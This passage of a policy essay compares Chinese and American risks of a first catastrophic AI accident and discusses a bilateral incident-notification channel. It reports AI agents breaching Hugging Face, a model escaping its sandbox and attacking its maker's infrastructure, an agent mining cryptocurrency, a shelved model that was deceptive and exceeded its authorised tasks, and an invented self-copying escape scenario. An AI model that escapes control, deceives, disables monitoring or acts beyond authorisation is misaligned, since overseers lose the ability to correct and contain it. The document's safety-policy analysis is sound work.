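China was much less open after that crash. Its aviation regulator cited national security in rejecting a request for information (AirlineGeeks' *Report on Deadly Crash Withheld Over National Security Concerns*), and by May 2026 it had still not published a final report. American investigators, who took part because the aircraft was American-made, released flight data that month after a public records request. The data indicate that someone deliberately cut off the fuel at 29,000 feet, according to Bloomberg (2026), and the San Mateo Daily Journal reports signs of a struggle in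 the cockpit. Evidently, China can still withhold information about an embarrassing accident even in its safest industry, though foreign involvement made that harder.

China's nuclear industry has a similar weakness. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, Beijing stopped approving new reactors for more than a year while it inspected the existing ones, a cautious decision for a country short of electricity. But in 2021 the public learned of damaged fuel rods at the Taishan plant only after CNN reported that the plant's French partner had asked Washington for permission to help. The French co-owner said it would have shut the reactor down under its own rules, and the Chinese operator did so about a week later.

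### Whether autocracies have more accidents or hide more

Comparisons between countries have the same problem as the coal figures, because autocracies that report fewer accidents may be safer or may be lying. Knutsen and Kolvani tried to avoid this problem for COVID-19 by using excess deaths, the number of deaths above what earlier years would predict. They compared these estimates with official COVID-19 deaths in up to 175 countries.

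Democracies reported far more deaths than autocracies, but mainly because autocracies left so many out. Actual deaths did not clearly differ between the two overall, but among states with capable administrations, democracies had fewer. China belongs to that group, so the finding favours Drexel and Kelley. It is still a correlation, from data that end before China abandoned its strict controls in December 2022, and the estimates are too rough to conclude much about any single country. A pandemic also tests how a government copes with a danger, which is weak evidence of how often its engineers cause one.

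There is broader evidence that autocracies falsify figures. A brief from V-Dem, a Swedish research institute that measures democracy, describes how some autocracies report more economic growth than satellite images of their lights at night suggest. It also cites a study in which self-censorship raised expressed support for the government by 20 percentage points or more. Self-censorship might also distort a survey that asked Chinese AI engineers whether the state supervises them well.

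Deaths are usually the most reliable accident figures, because an employer can pass off a broken arm as an injury at home much more easily than it can hide a death. IStories' *I’m so Tired of Burying My Friends* (2021) applies this reasoning to Russia, where reported workplace accidents fell 6.5-fold in 20 years while deaths fell only fourfold, which suggests that employers were hiding injuries. Most AI failures inside a laboratory are easier to hide than injuries or deaths, because they hurt nobody and leave nothing visible to neighbours. Comparing the number of AI incidents that China and the United States have each disclosed would therefore be a poor way to judge which has more.

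### Chernobyl, and disasters in democracies

Chernobyl is a better analogy than Drexel and Kelley make it, because secrecy helped cause the explosion as well as worsening its effects. A similar Soviet reactor near Leningrad had a serious accident in 1975. In 1983, tests at a plant in Lithuania showed that inserting the control rods, which should reduce the reactor's power, could briefly raise it. The designers knew of this flaw, but nobody properly warned Chernobyl's operators. On 26 April 1986 the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, and the flaw probably helped destroy the reactor. The authorities took about 36 hours to evacuate the nearest town and told the public nothing until a Swedish power station detected the radiation.

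An American company made a similar mistake before the accident at Three Mile Island. In September 1977, a valve stuck open at a nuclear plant in Ohio and the operators misread what was happening. An engineer at the manufacturer warned in a memo that it could happen again, but the warning didn't reach the operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open there 18 months after the Ohio incident, and part of the core melted. A presidential commission published a full account within months, and the power companies founded an institute to share reports of near-accidents, whereas Soviet engineers waited years for an honest public account of Chernobyl's design flaws.

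The Boeing 737 MAX may be a closer parallel to AI than either reactor. Boeing was competing hard with Airbus, and it told American regulators too little about software that could push the aircraft's nose down. The regulators had left much of the safety assessment to the company. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, before any other large country, and the United States was among the last. China's decision was right, though its trade dispute with Washington at the time may have made it easier.

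Openness doesn't guarantee reform either. After an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, American investigators published their final report within a year. Six months later, their 50 safety recommendations were still open (Homendy, 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*). Democracies can be slow and secretive too. India's investigators missed the one-year deadline to explain the Air India crash of June 2025, citing an unfinished engine examination (CNA, 2026, *Air India crash report delayed due to unfinished engine examination*). An American safety group has also accused them of withholding data (Gajara, 2026, *US Aviation Safety Group Accuses AAIB Of Withholding Critical Data*). But in India an outside group can make that accusation in a newspaper, which is much harder in China.

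### Which industry AI resembles

Chinese AI as a whole looks more like coal mining than aviation. Many private companies compete, their managers profit from speed, and a company that wants to hide a failure usually can. An engineer who switches off a monitoring tool because its alerts keep interrupting a training run is doing much the same thing as someone who covers a gas sensor in a mine. Inspectors who see only what a company prepares for them will miss the same kinds of problems that inspectors missed at Liushenyu.

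The most powerful models come from a much smaller group, perhaps a dozen developers, for which aviation is a better comparison. These companies want foreign users and a good reputation abroad. Outsiders can download and test many of their models, as British and American government testers have done with Kimi K3. This testing provides some of the outside inspection that made flying safer, but testers can learn little from a finished model about what went wrong during its training.

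AI lacks two other things that helped the airlines. China could copy aviation rules that had worked for decades, while no country yet has settled standards for preventing a loss of control over AI. Airlines also had many separate crashes to learn from. Aviation safety took about ten years to improve and coal mine safety about twenty, and thousands of people died in the meantime. At the pace of AI development, a catastrophic accident might come before enough smaller ones have forced reform.

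### How much the record should change anyone's mind

The record is weak evidence about where an AI accident will start. The disasters on Drexel and Kelley's list had unrelated causes, such as a faulty guidance system and an animal virus, and these provide little evidence about how carefully DeepSeek trains a model. Several Chinese industries also became much safer while growing quickly.

China's record with other hazardous technologies should make readers noticeably more worried about concealment in AI. The China Eastern investigation and the Liushenyu mine suggest that the habit of hiding bad news has persisted since the three health crises, and it could affect AI even though the technology is new. The disclosures about the agent ROME and MiniMax's M4 are evidence against this, but both companies made them voluntarily, and neither had a disaster to explain.

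Concealment mostly affects what happens after an accident, but it can also lead to another one, as Chernobyl shows. If a Chinese laboratory found that a model sometimes disabled its own monitoring and kept this secret, other laboratories using similar methods would have to discover the fault on their own. An American laboratory could also keep such a fault secret, but its staff would have a better chance of getting the press to report it.

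## Whether the leading or the following country is likelier to cause the first catastrophe

Even if Chinese developers are more careless than American ones, an American company could still cause the first catastrophic accident, because American companies usually reach each dangerous capability first. How much this head start matters depends on how long it is, how dangerous the new models are, and how much more accident-prone the Chinese developers are.

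### How far behind Chinese models are

Analysts usually measure the capability gap backwards, by how long ago an American model was as good as today's best Chinese model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) distinguishes this from the forward gap, the time Chinese developers will need to match today's best American model. The forward gap matters more for accidents because it is how long only American developers have a new ability, but it has to be forecast.

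The US government's testers have the clearest method for measuring the gap between Chinese and American models. CAISI (2026), which evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro, gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(θ−δ))). A model therefore has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties from the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests, giving equal weight to five fields such as hacking and mathematics. It then looked for the date when American models had reached V4 Pro's level.

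The table also includes two later models. The figures for GLM-5.2 come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and scaling01 used a similar method to calculate the figure for Kimi K3 from early results.

| Chinese model | Ability measured | American model at a similar level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General | GPT-5, August 2025 | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | About 6 months |
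| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | About 4 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | General | Between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 to 5.3 months |

The research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed by 7 months on average since 2023, and never by less than 4 or more than 14. The estimates for mid-2026 are at the short end of that range. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro were 4 to 7 months behind closed models at hacking, down from 6 to 10 months for open models through most of 2025.

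Some published gaps look much smaller because they are differences in test scores. Stanford University put the gap at 2.7%, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% for June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year (ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026)). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3% in October. Such averages depend heavily on how many easy tests they include. In CAISI's evaluation, V4 Pro scored 96% on a school mathematics contest and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 99%. On an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%.

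The measured gap in months also depends on the choice of tests. V4 Pro was about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose to report. Kimi K3 was less than two months behind on Artificial Analysis's index, which gives 58% of its weight to agents and short coding tasks. After Kimi K3 came out, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute declared that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. China may have caught up in some commercial uses, but it is doubtful that it has in the abilities most likely to cause a catastrophe, since Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models at hacking.

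On scaling01's central estimates, Moonshot or Z.ai would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview about eight and a half to nine months after its April 2026 release. But a model can cause an accident while its developer is still testing it, and Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for six weeks before its release, which would lengthen the head start a little. Chinese laboratories also use models before publishing them, so the size of the correction depends on the difference between the two delays, which outsiders can't measure.

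### What distillation and chip limits do to the gap

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A Reuters investigation, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that the practice had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In an early example from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. They paid for each answer once and could reuse it without paying again.

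Sources disagree about how much of the narrowing distillation explains. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese companies said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. In September, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, and China called the accusation groundless (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

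Distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model does. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so much weaker at hacking than in general use. The worry about accidents is that a developer could copy a useful skill without the precautions that went with it. A developer can train a model to plan a long task with a few thousand good answers, but won't learn from them what went wrong when the American company tested its own agents.

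American companies have become better at blocking distillation, and this seems to be slowing their rivals. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because of these safeguards, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A new American rule could delay the model further, into 2027. Since 19 November, Chinese companies have needed licences to rent large amounts of advanced computing power in data centres abroad. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to this computing power.

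A company's newest flagship model is three months old on average if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one a year. Moonshot's typical lag would therefore grow by about three months even if each new model were as close to the frontier as before. Developers can partly make up for this with better engineering. In November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, an improved version of a smaller model that it says performs as well as models about three to four times the size.

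Chip limits also mean that China can run fewer AI agents, so there are fewer chances for one to cause an accident. Jordan Schneider, the founder of ChinaTalk, estimates in CFR's *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute* that the rest of the world has 10 to 12 times as much AI computing power as China. But American cloud companies can run Chinese open-weight models too, so the number of agents running on Chinese models isn't limited by the number of chips in China.

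### Eric Xu and the risks that Chinese developers can't yet feel

The best-known argument that the danger still comes mostly from American AI was made by Huawei chairman Eric Xu, who said Chinese developers may need to speed up before they can feel the risks. He was answering a question in Shanghai on 17 September 2026 about American calls to slow down. He reasoned that the leading American companies have so much computing power that perhaps only they know how advanced their models are, according to Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* (2026).

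His conclusion doesn't follow from his premise, because a developer that hasn't reached a danger could use the time to prepare for it. Chinese developers can also read about American incidents without reproducing them. Huawei is China's main domestic supplier of AI computing equipment, so it gains when others build faster.

The premise is more plausible. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab told the Wall Street Journal that people in American laboratories "may see more dangerous things than people in Chinese labs" because progress there is faster and closer to the frontier (Stan (2026), in *‘Speed up their pace’*). Thorbecke reported that Qian also thinks Westerners underestimate Chinese work on self-improving AI. These views are compatible, since American developers may encounter most dangers first even if Chinese developers are closer behind on self-improving AI, one of the most serious,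 than foreigners think.

Xu also said that Chinese AI progress is relatively transparent because most of the models are open source, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *华为徐直军回应“美国同行呼吁放缓AI开发”* (2026). Anyone can download and test the finished models, but research inside a laboratory, where self-improving AI would first appear, is much less transparent. Xu's premise was also starting to look dated by the end of 2026, since MiniMax said its M4 model had escaped a sandbox and attacked the company's own infrastructure.

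### More danger in America, or more disclosure

The most serious known incident was an American accident, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Lim and Kok describe the attackers as an autonomous swarm of 700 agents. Schneider says that Hugging Face, a company that knows AI well, at first believed the attackers were Chinese and called the FBI, and only learned two days later that they came from an OpenAI test.

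In September, OpenAI shelved a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). This is evidence of danger at the frontier, because a leading company had trained a powerful model that it didn't trust. It is also evidence of caution, because OpenAI found the problem before release and gave up the launch.

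American companies have more such incidents on record than Chinese ones, but the record includes only incidents that somebody disclosed. If American companies have twice as many known incidents and are twice as likely to disclose each one, the true numbers are equal. American disclosure is probably increasing. OpenAI promised in September to report regularly on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, and California's law requires developers to report the most dangerous incidents. The American count could therefore rise next year even if the models behave better.

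Accidents that hurt outsiders are better evidence, because the victims can report them too. Hugging Face noticed the break-in itself and would have had every reason to publicise it whatever OpenAI did. No Chinese developer is known to have caused anything comparable. This isn't conclusive, because a victim may fail to trace an attack or may be a Chinese company that prefers to keep quiet. But it is a reason to think that American companies caused more serious accidents in 2026 and weren't merely more open about them.

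That wouldn't make them more careless. They have stronger models and far more computing power, so they may run many more agents, and more agents will have more accidents even if each one is equally safe. Carelessness is about accidents per agent or per test, but the total number of accidents matters more for predicting where the first catastrophe will happen.

### What formal models of a race assume

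Drexel and Kelley assume that a challenger takes more risks than a leader. Game theorists have studied a similar question with simple mathematical models. The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman.

In the model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI won't cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so its progress is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the most progress wins. Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

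Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and e is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the follower could overtake it by choosing just under 0.4. Overtaking would be worth almost 0.4 to the follower and letting the leader win would be worth 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, so the follower would overtake. To prevent this, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.4, where the follower gains nothing by overtaking, and the follower chooses 0.2. In general, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. When that level is below 1, the follower's is lower than the leader's by the size of the lead.

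So the model supports the claim that followers take more risk. The claim also holds if each team knows only its own capability, because weaker teams then choose less safety. If the teams don't know their own capabilities, they all choose the same level of safety.

But the follower in this model never causes the disaster, because the leader always wins and only the winner builds an AI. In the example, the leader has a 60% chance of destroying everything because the follower's willingness to gamble has forced it to hurry. Taken literally, the model implies that the catastrophe would happen in the leading country, with the follower partly to blame.

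The model also partly supports the case for a bigger American lead. If the lead in the example grows from 0.2 to 0.3, the leader's safety level rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and the follower's from 0.2 to 0.3. The follower therefore takes more care as it falls further behind, contrary to the idea that challengers gamble. More teams, more enmity and more information about capabilities generally make the race more dangerous.

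Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager examined the point about information more closely in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). In their model, teams also trade safety for performance, and a disaster hurts everyone. The main difference is that better performance makes victory more likely without guaranteeing it. They found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is decisive. Knowing more about a rival can make a race safer or more dangerous, because teams compete harder and cut safety when they learn they are close, but can relax when they learn they are far apart.

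These results mostly concern how close the rivals are, so they offer little direct support for a rule that the follower is more reckless. They suggest that the news that Kimi K3 had nearly caught up could make both countries less careful.

In both models, the race has one prize, and the loser's choices no longer matter once it is won. AI development hasn't worked like that so far. OpenAI and Moonshot both keep releasing AI systems, and either could cause an accident before or after the other reaches some milestone. The models are useful for understanding incentives, but working out which country is likelier to have the first accident requires a calculation in which both can have one.

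### How much protection a lag gives

The following calculation uses invented numbers. Suppose AI can cause a catastrophe once it reaches a certain level of ability, and the leading country reaches that level first. From then on, the leader has catastrophic accidents at a yearly rate h. A rate of 0.05 means roughly a 5% chance of an accident in a year, and a rate of 1 means about a 63% chance. The follower reaches the same level L years later, and its accident rate is k times the leader's.

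The follower can cause the first accident only if the leader gets through the lag without one, which has probability e^(−hL). After that, the two rates are h and kh, so the follower's share of the danger is k/(1+k). The probability that the follower causes the first accident is therefore:

e^(−hL) × k/(1+k)

The table uses a lag of nine months (L = 0.75), close to scaling01's forecast for Mythos Preview.

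| Leader's yearly accident rate (h) | Follower equally accident-prone (k = 1) | Follower three times as accident-prone (k = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 48% | 72% |
| 0.2 | 43% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 52% |
| 1 | 24% | 35% |

A nine-month lead does little to make the leader the likelier source of the first catastrophe unless the yearly risk is high. At a yearly rate of 0.05, the leader will probably get through those nine months safely, and then both countries face the risk for years. The follower therefore has to be only about 8% more accident-prone than the leader to be the likelier source. If the follower is three times as accident-prone (k = 3), the leader is the likelier source only if its yearly rate is above about 0.54.

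If chip limits lengthened the lag from six months to nine, the follower's probability of causing the first catastrophe with k = 3 would fall only from 73% to 72% at the low rate, but from 45% to 35% at the high rate. People who think a catastrophe is likely within a year of the dangerous level should therefore care much more about the size of the American lead than people who think the yearly risk is small. Chip limits might also change k, in either direction.

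The result depends heavily on k, and nobody knows its value. Daniel Remler of CNAS reports in *Red Lines* (2026) that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions. But in CAISI's later tests, none of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, although it resisted newly designed attacks less well than American closed models. The results differ a lot between these two Chinese developers, and hijacking is only one way an agent can go wrong.

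The value of k also depends on how many agents each country runs. If the follower ran a tenth as many agents as the leader, but each was three times as accident-prone, k would be 0.3, and the follower's probability at the low rate would be 22% instead of 72%. Schneider's figures on computing power make this a realistic possibility, at least for accidents involving agents that run inside China.

The calculation also assumes that the danger stays constant once a country reaches the critical level. But the leader would keep building more powerful models, and each might be more dangerous than the last. Suppose instead that the danger grows steadily from a very low level, and that the follower's models go through the same stages nine months later with three times the risk at each stage. The follower then has a 64% chance of causing the first accident if the danger doubles every year, and a 39%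 chance if it doubles every four months. So a lag reduces the follower's chance of causing the first accident much more when the danger is growing quickly, even if the danger is still low today.

The follower may also learn from the leader's mistakes, because the head start gives it time to copy precautions before it needs them. If American incidents taught Chinese developers enough to halve their accident rate, k would fall from 3 to 1.5, and their probability of causing the first catastrophe at the low rate would fall from 72% to 58%. If they learned enough to cut their accident rate by two-thirds, k would be 1 and the probability 48%.

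This works only if the leader has failures short of a catastrophe and publishes enough about them for others to learn from. At the low rate, the leader has a 96% chance of getting through the nine months without a catastrophe, so the follower would have to learn from smaller incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in. A Chinese accident would be more likely if American companies kept such incidents secret, or if Chinese companies assumed the problem was years away.

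## What agreements between states could do about AI accidents

Developers can learn from a foreign accident only if they hear about it. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. By mid-November they had not announced who would answer a call or which incidents would require one.

### The talks from 2024 to 2026

In May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first talks specifically on AI risk. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese about American restrictions, and no second round followed before Joe Biden left office. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a first shared statement about something AI must not do, though neither side can check that the other complies.

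Donald Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Beijing in May 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that the two governments agreed there to new talks but announced few details. The talks then became part of the trade negotiations. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue, though it was the first only under the trade mechanism.

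Accounts of that week's summit in Washington disagree about whether the two sides agreed on a channel, probably because their authors wrote at different times:

- On 21 September, Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that Beijing hadn't said whether it accepted.
- Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, wrote that the summit had ended "without a formal AI agreement". They last edited the piece just before 6 p.m. in Washington on 25 September.
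- The White House published its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), less than six hours later. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that it included the channel.
- China's list of outcomes appeared the next morning, Washington time. It says that the two countries "agree to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" (Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026)).

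The US and Chinese governments agreed to create a channel but published no rules for running it. On 10 November, Bessent said the two sides were still setting it up, according to *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

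It is unclear whether the follow-up session planned for November took place, but Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked for more coordination against AI's security risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, mentions neither a separate AI session nor progress on the channel. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement that the other accounts don't mention.

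Five days after the meeting, Gilad Abiri's Caixin essay *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the session as scheduled for November. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the leaders may have counted their own conversation as the dialogue. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

An American near-accident may have helped the proposal. The Chinese commentator Wang Zhiyuan points out that two days before the New York talks, CNN reported on an AI error from that spring. An American military analyst had asked a chatbot about a Chinese cargo ship and got a false answer that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were already flying to support a boarding when a senior analyst realised the claim was baseless. Neither government has linked the episode to the channel, and the Pentagon declined to comment, so the timing may be a coincidence.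 Still, if the boarding had gone ahead, Beijing would obviously have wanted a prompt explanation.

### How notification would work

The two governments first need to decide which incidents require a call. Bessent's original proposal covered threats to national security, and Wang notes that the governments haven't settled who decides whether an incident meets that standard. If each government decides for itself, it can always stay silent. But a very low threshold would require more calls than the channel could handle. Wang reports that the British research group CLTR had counted 1,664 incidents of AI loss of control by August 2026, including 306 in July.

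One workable rule would ask four questions about an incident:

1. Has the system acted outside its developer's control?
2. Is it still active, or could other systems soon do the same?
3. Has it reached another country, or could it?
4. Could the other government mistake it for an attack?

Two "yes" answers would require a warning. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would have required one. The ROME agent's attempt to mine cryptocurrency might not have, if its developers were sure that they had closed the connection and that other agents wouldn't try the same thing.

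The governments also have to decide which offices would contact each other in an emergency. Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice-Premier He lead the talks, but neither runs an emergency desk. The natural contacts would be technical offices with staff on duty at night, such as America's cybersecurity agency and China's computer emergency centre. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told China Daily that several departments in each country may have to coordinate, because AI affects so many sectors (*Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026)).

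A first message could be short. The sender would say when the incident began, what the system has done, how to recognise it on a network and how to stop it. The most important thing to say might be that the incident was an accident. The sender wouldn't need to explain how the developer trained the model, and could leave the cause for a later message.

None of this works unless companies report incidents to their own governments. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, says that China and the United States should settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what to share and what happens to those who don't report. China's four-hour rule for serious cybersecurity incidents and California's 24-hour rule for developers are a start, but California's reports go to the state, and state officials would still have to alert Washington.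 An agreement would need both countries to impose matching reporting duties on their companies, preferably with protection for employees who report incidents when their managers won't.

### An invented incident, hour by hour

Suppose a developer in Shanghai is testing an unreleased agent at 10 p.m. on a Friday in December, when it is 9 a.m. in Washington.

| Hour | What happens if the system works | How it could fail |
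|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent finds a real route to the internet and starts copying itself to rented servers | |
| 2 | An engineer notices strange traffic and stops the test | No alarm goes off, or she thinks stopping the test has ended the problem |
| 5 | She finds copies on American servers and tells her manager | She keeps quiet, or he decides to wait until Monday because a launch is near |
| 9 | The company tells the provincial internet office | It decides that a test result isn't a cybersecurity incident |
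| 12 | The provincial office tells Beijing | Officials try to fix the problem before their superiors hear of it |
| 14 | Beijing alerts Washington, where it is 11 p.m. | Nobody answers, or the person who does can't act |
| 16 | Washington warns cloud companies, which delete the copies | The message is too vague, or Washington takes it for a cover story |

The warning has to get through six steps after the escape. If each step works nine times in ten and failures are independent, the whole chain works about 53% of the time (0.9^6). Cutting the chain to four steps would raise this to about 66%. The easiest way to do that would be to let the developer alert a foreign technical centre directly and copy in its own government. But since 2021 Chinese rules have forbidden people to pass undisclosed software flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker, so Beijing would probably have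 to make an exception.

Suppose nobody sends a warning, and an American hospital group finds an intruder on its network at hour 20. The traffic leads to a Chinese company, so investigators suspect an attack. In July, Hugging Face similarly mistook OpenAI's agents for Chinese hackers at first. A warning at hour 14 would give the hospitals six more hours, but it might help even more by stopping Washington from retaliating for an accident.

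Notification would help much less with an accident that is over within minutes, such as a market crash. It also would not let anyone recall a model whose weights are public, though users could learn what to look for.

### What earlier agreements achieved

States have made similar promises about nuclear accidents, epidemics and naval encounters.

| Agreement | What it requires | Results |
|---|---|---|
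| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, 1986 | Warn affected states "forthwith" of a release that may cross a border and matter for their safety | Almost every nuclear state joined, but at least one apparent release went unreported |
| International Health Regulations, 2005 version | Assess an event within 48 hours and notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of the assessment | Prompt reports of some outbreaks, a poor start to COVID-19 |
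| US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Avoid dangerous manoeuvres and mock attacks, use agreed signals and meet every year | Far fewer dangerous encounters, according to the US Navy |

Governments negotiated the nuclear convention within five months of Chernobyl, and both China and the United States belong to it. It specifies what to report, including the time, place, likely cause and expected spread of the release, and requires each member to have a contact point available around the clock, but it sets no penalties for failing to report. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, probably to the Mayak nuclear complex, but Russia denied that there had been an accident there and no country reported one. The stations could detect the release because radioactive particles drift across borders,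 but an AI fault that stays inside a laboratory leaves no such trace for other countries to find.

Under the health regulations, a government has to report an event that meets at least two of four criteria: seriousness, unusualness, a risk of international spread, and a risk of trade or travel restrictions. The WHO can also act on reports from other sources and ask a government to reply within 24 hours. At the start of COVID-19, the WHO learned of the Wuhan cases from a notice on the city health commission's website and an online disease bulletin. It asked China for information on 1 January 2020, and China replied on 3 January, after the deadline. But because the WHO could act on outside sources, it didn't have to wait for China to report the cases before asking about them. An AI agreement should have the same rule, because a victim or a cloud company may find an escaped agent before any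 government admits to it.

The health regulations also show why an honest government might hesitate to report an accident. South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, and other countries banned flights from southern Africa within days. If China reported an escaped agent and the United States immediately banned the company's models, China might not report the next one. The two governments could promise not to impose penalties based on prompt reports, though an American president would find that promise hard to keep after serious harm.

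The naval agreement had the best results of the three, although it didn't rely on either country admitting to an accident. American and Soviet warships met constantly at sea, so each navy could see whether the other was following the rules. Officers from both sides also met every year to review incidents, even when relations were very bad. In 1985 John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said incidents had become much less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. AI developers don't have regular encounters like those at sea, but their engineers could still review incidents together every year.

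The record of calls between Washington and Beijing is much worse. According to Lim and Kok, American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. After the US military shot down a Chinese balloon over the Atlantic in February 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. Beijing refused, and later said that Washington hadn't created the right atmosphere for a call.

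The equipment existed in both cases, but whether to answer was a political decision. An AI channel would be more reliable if technical staff could accept a written warning without their leaders agreeing to a conversation. Technical staff should also use the channel often for small matters, so that the first message they receive isn't about a catastrophe. The two militaries promised in September to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication, which could cover incidents involving AI in weapons.

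### Preventing accidents

Bessent expects the dialogue to cover more than warnings. In a speech before the Shenzhen meeting, he said the two sides would exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Abiri also thinks the next subject should be what developers must do before releasing a powerful system, because notification starts only after something has gone wrong.

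The main preventive measures differ in how much each side would have to reveal.

| Measure | What a rival could learn | How to check compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Shared safety tests | Which abilities the other side fears, and how strong its models are | Repeat the tests on released models |
| Exchange of safety techniques | Sometimes, how to build a more useful model | Little need, since the recipient benefits from using them |
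| Common danger thresholds | How close a developer is to each threshold | Outside evaluators' reports |
| Verified limits on training | Where the data centres are, and possibly how a developer trains its models | Inspections, chip records and electricity use |

#### Shared tests

The two countries could give their developers the same tests and publish comparable results. Tests of whether an agent disables its shutdown script are good candidates, because they would be of little use to an attacker. A bank of questions about making a pathogen is much more sensitive, so each country might keep its own questions secret and share only the method for writing and scoring them.

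Beijing would gain more from joint testing, and American companies would have more to lose. American testers have already examined Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, since anyone can download Chinese open-weight models. Chinese testers can't download the best American models, and the leading American companies don't sell access in China. A laboratory in a third country that both governments trusted could test the closed models, though it would need strong protection against theft.

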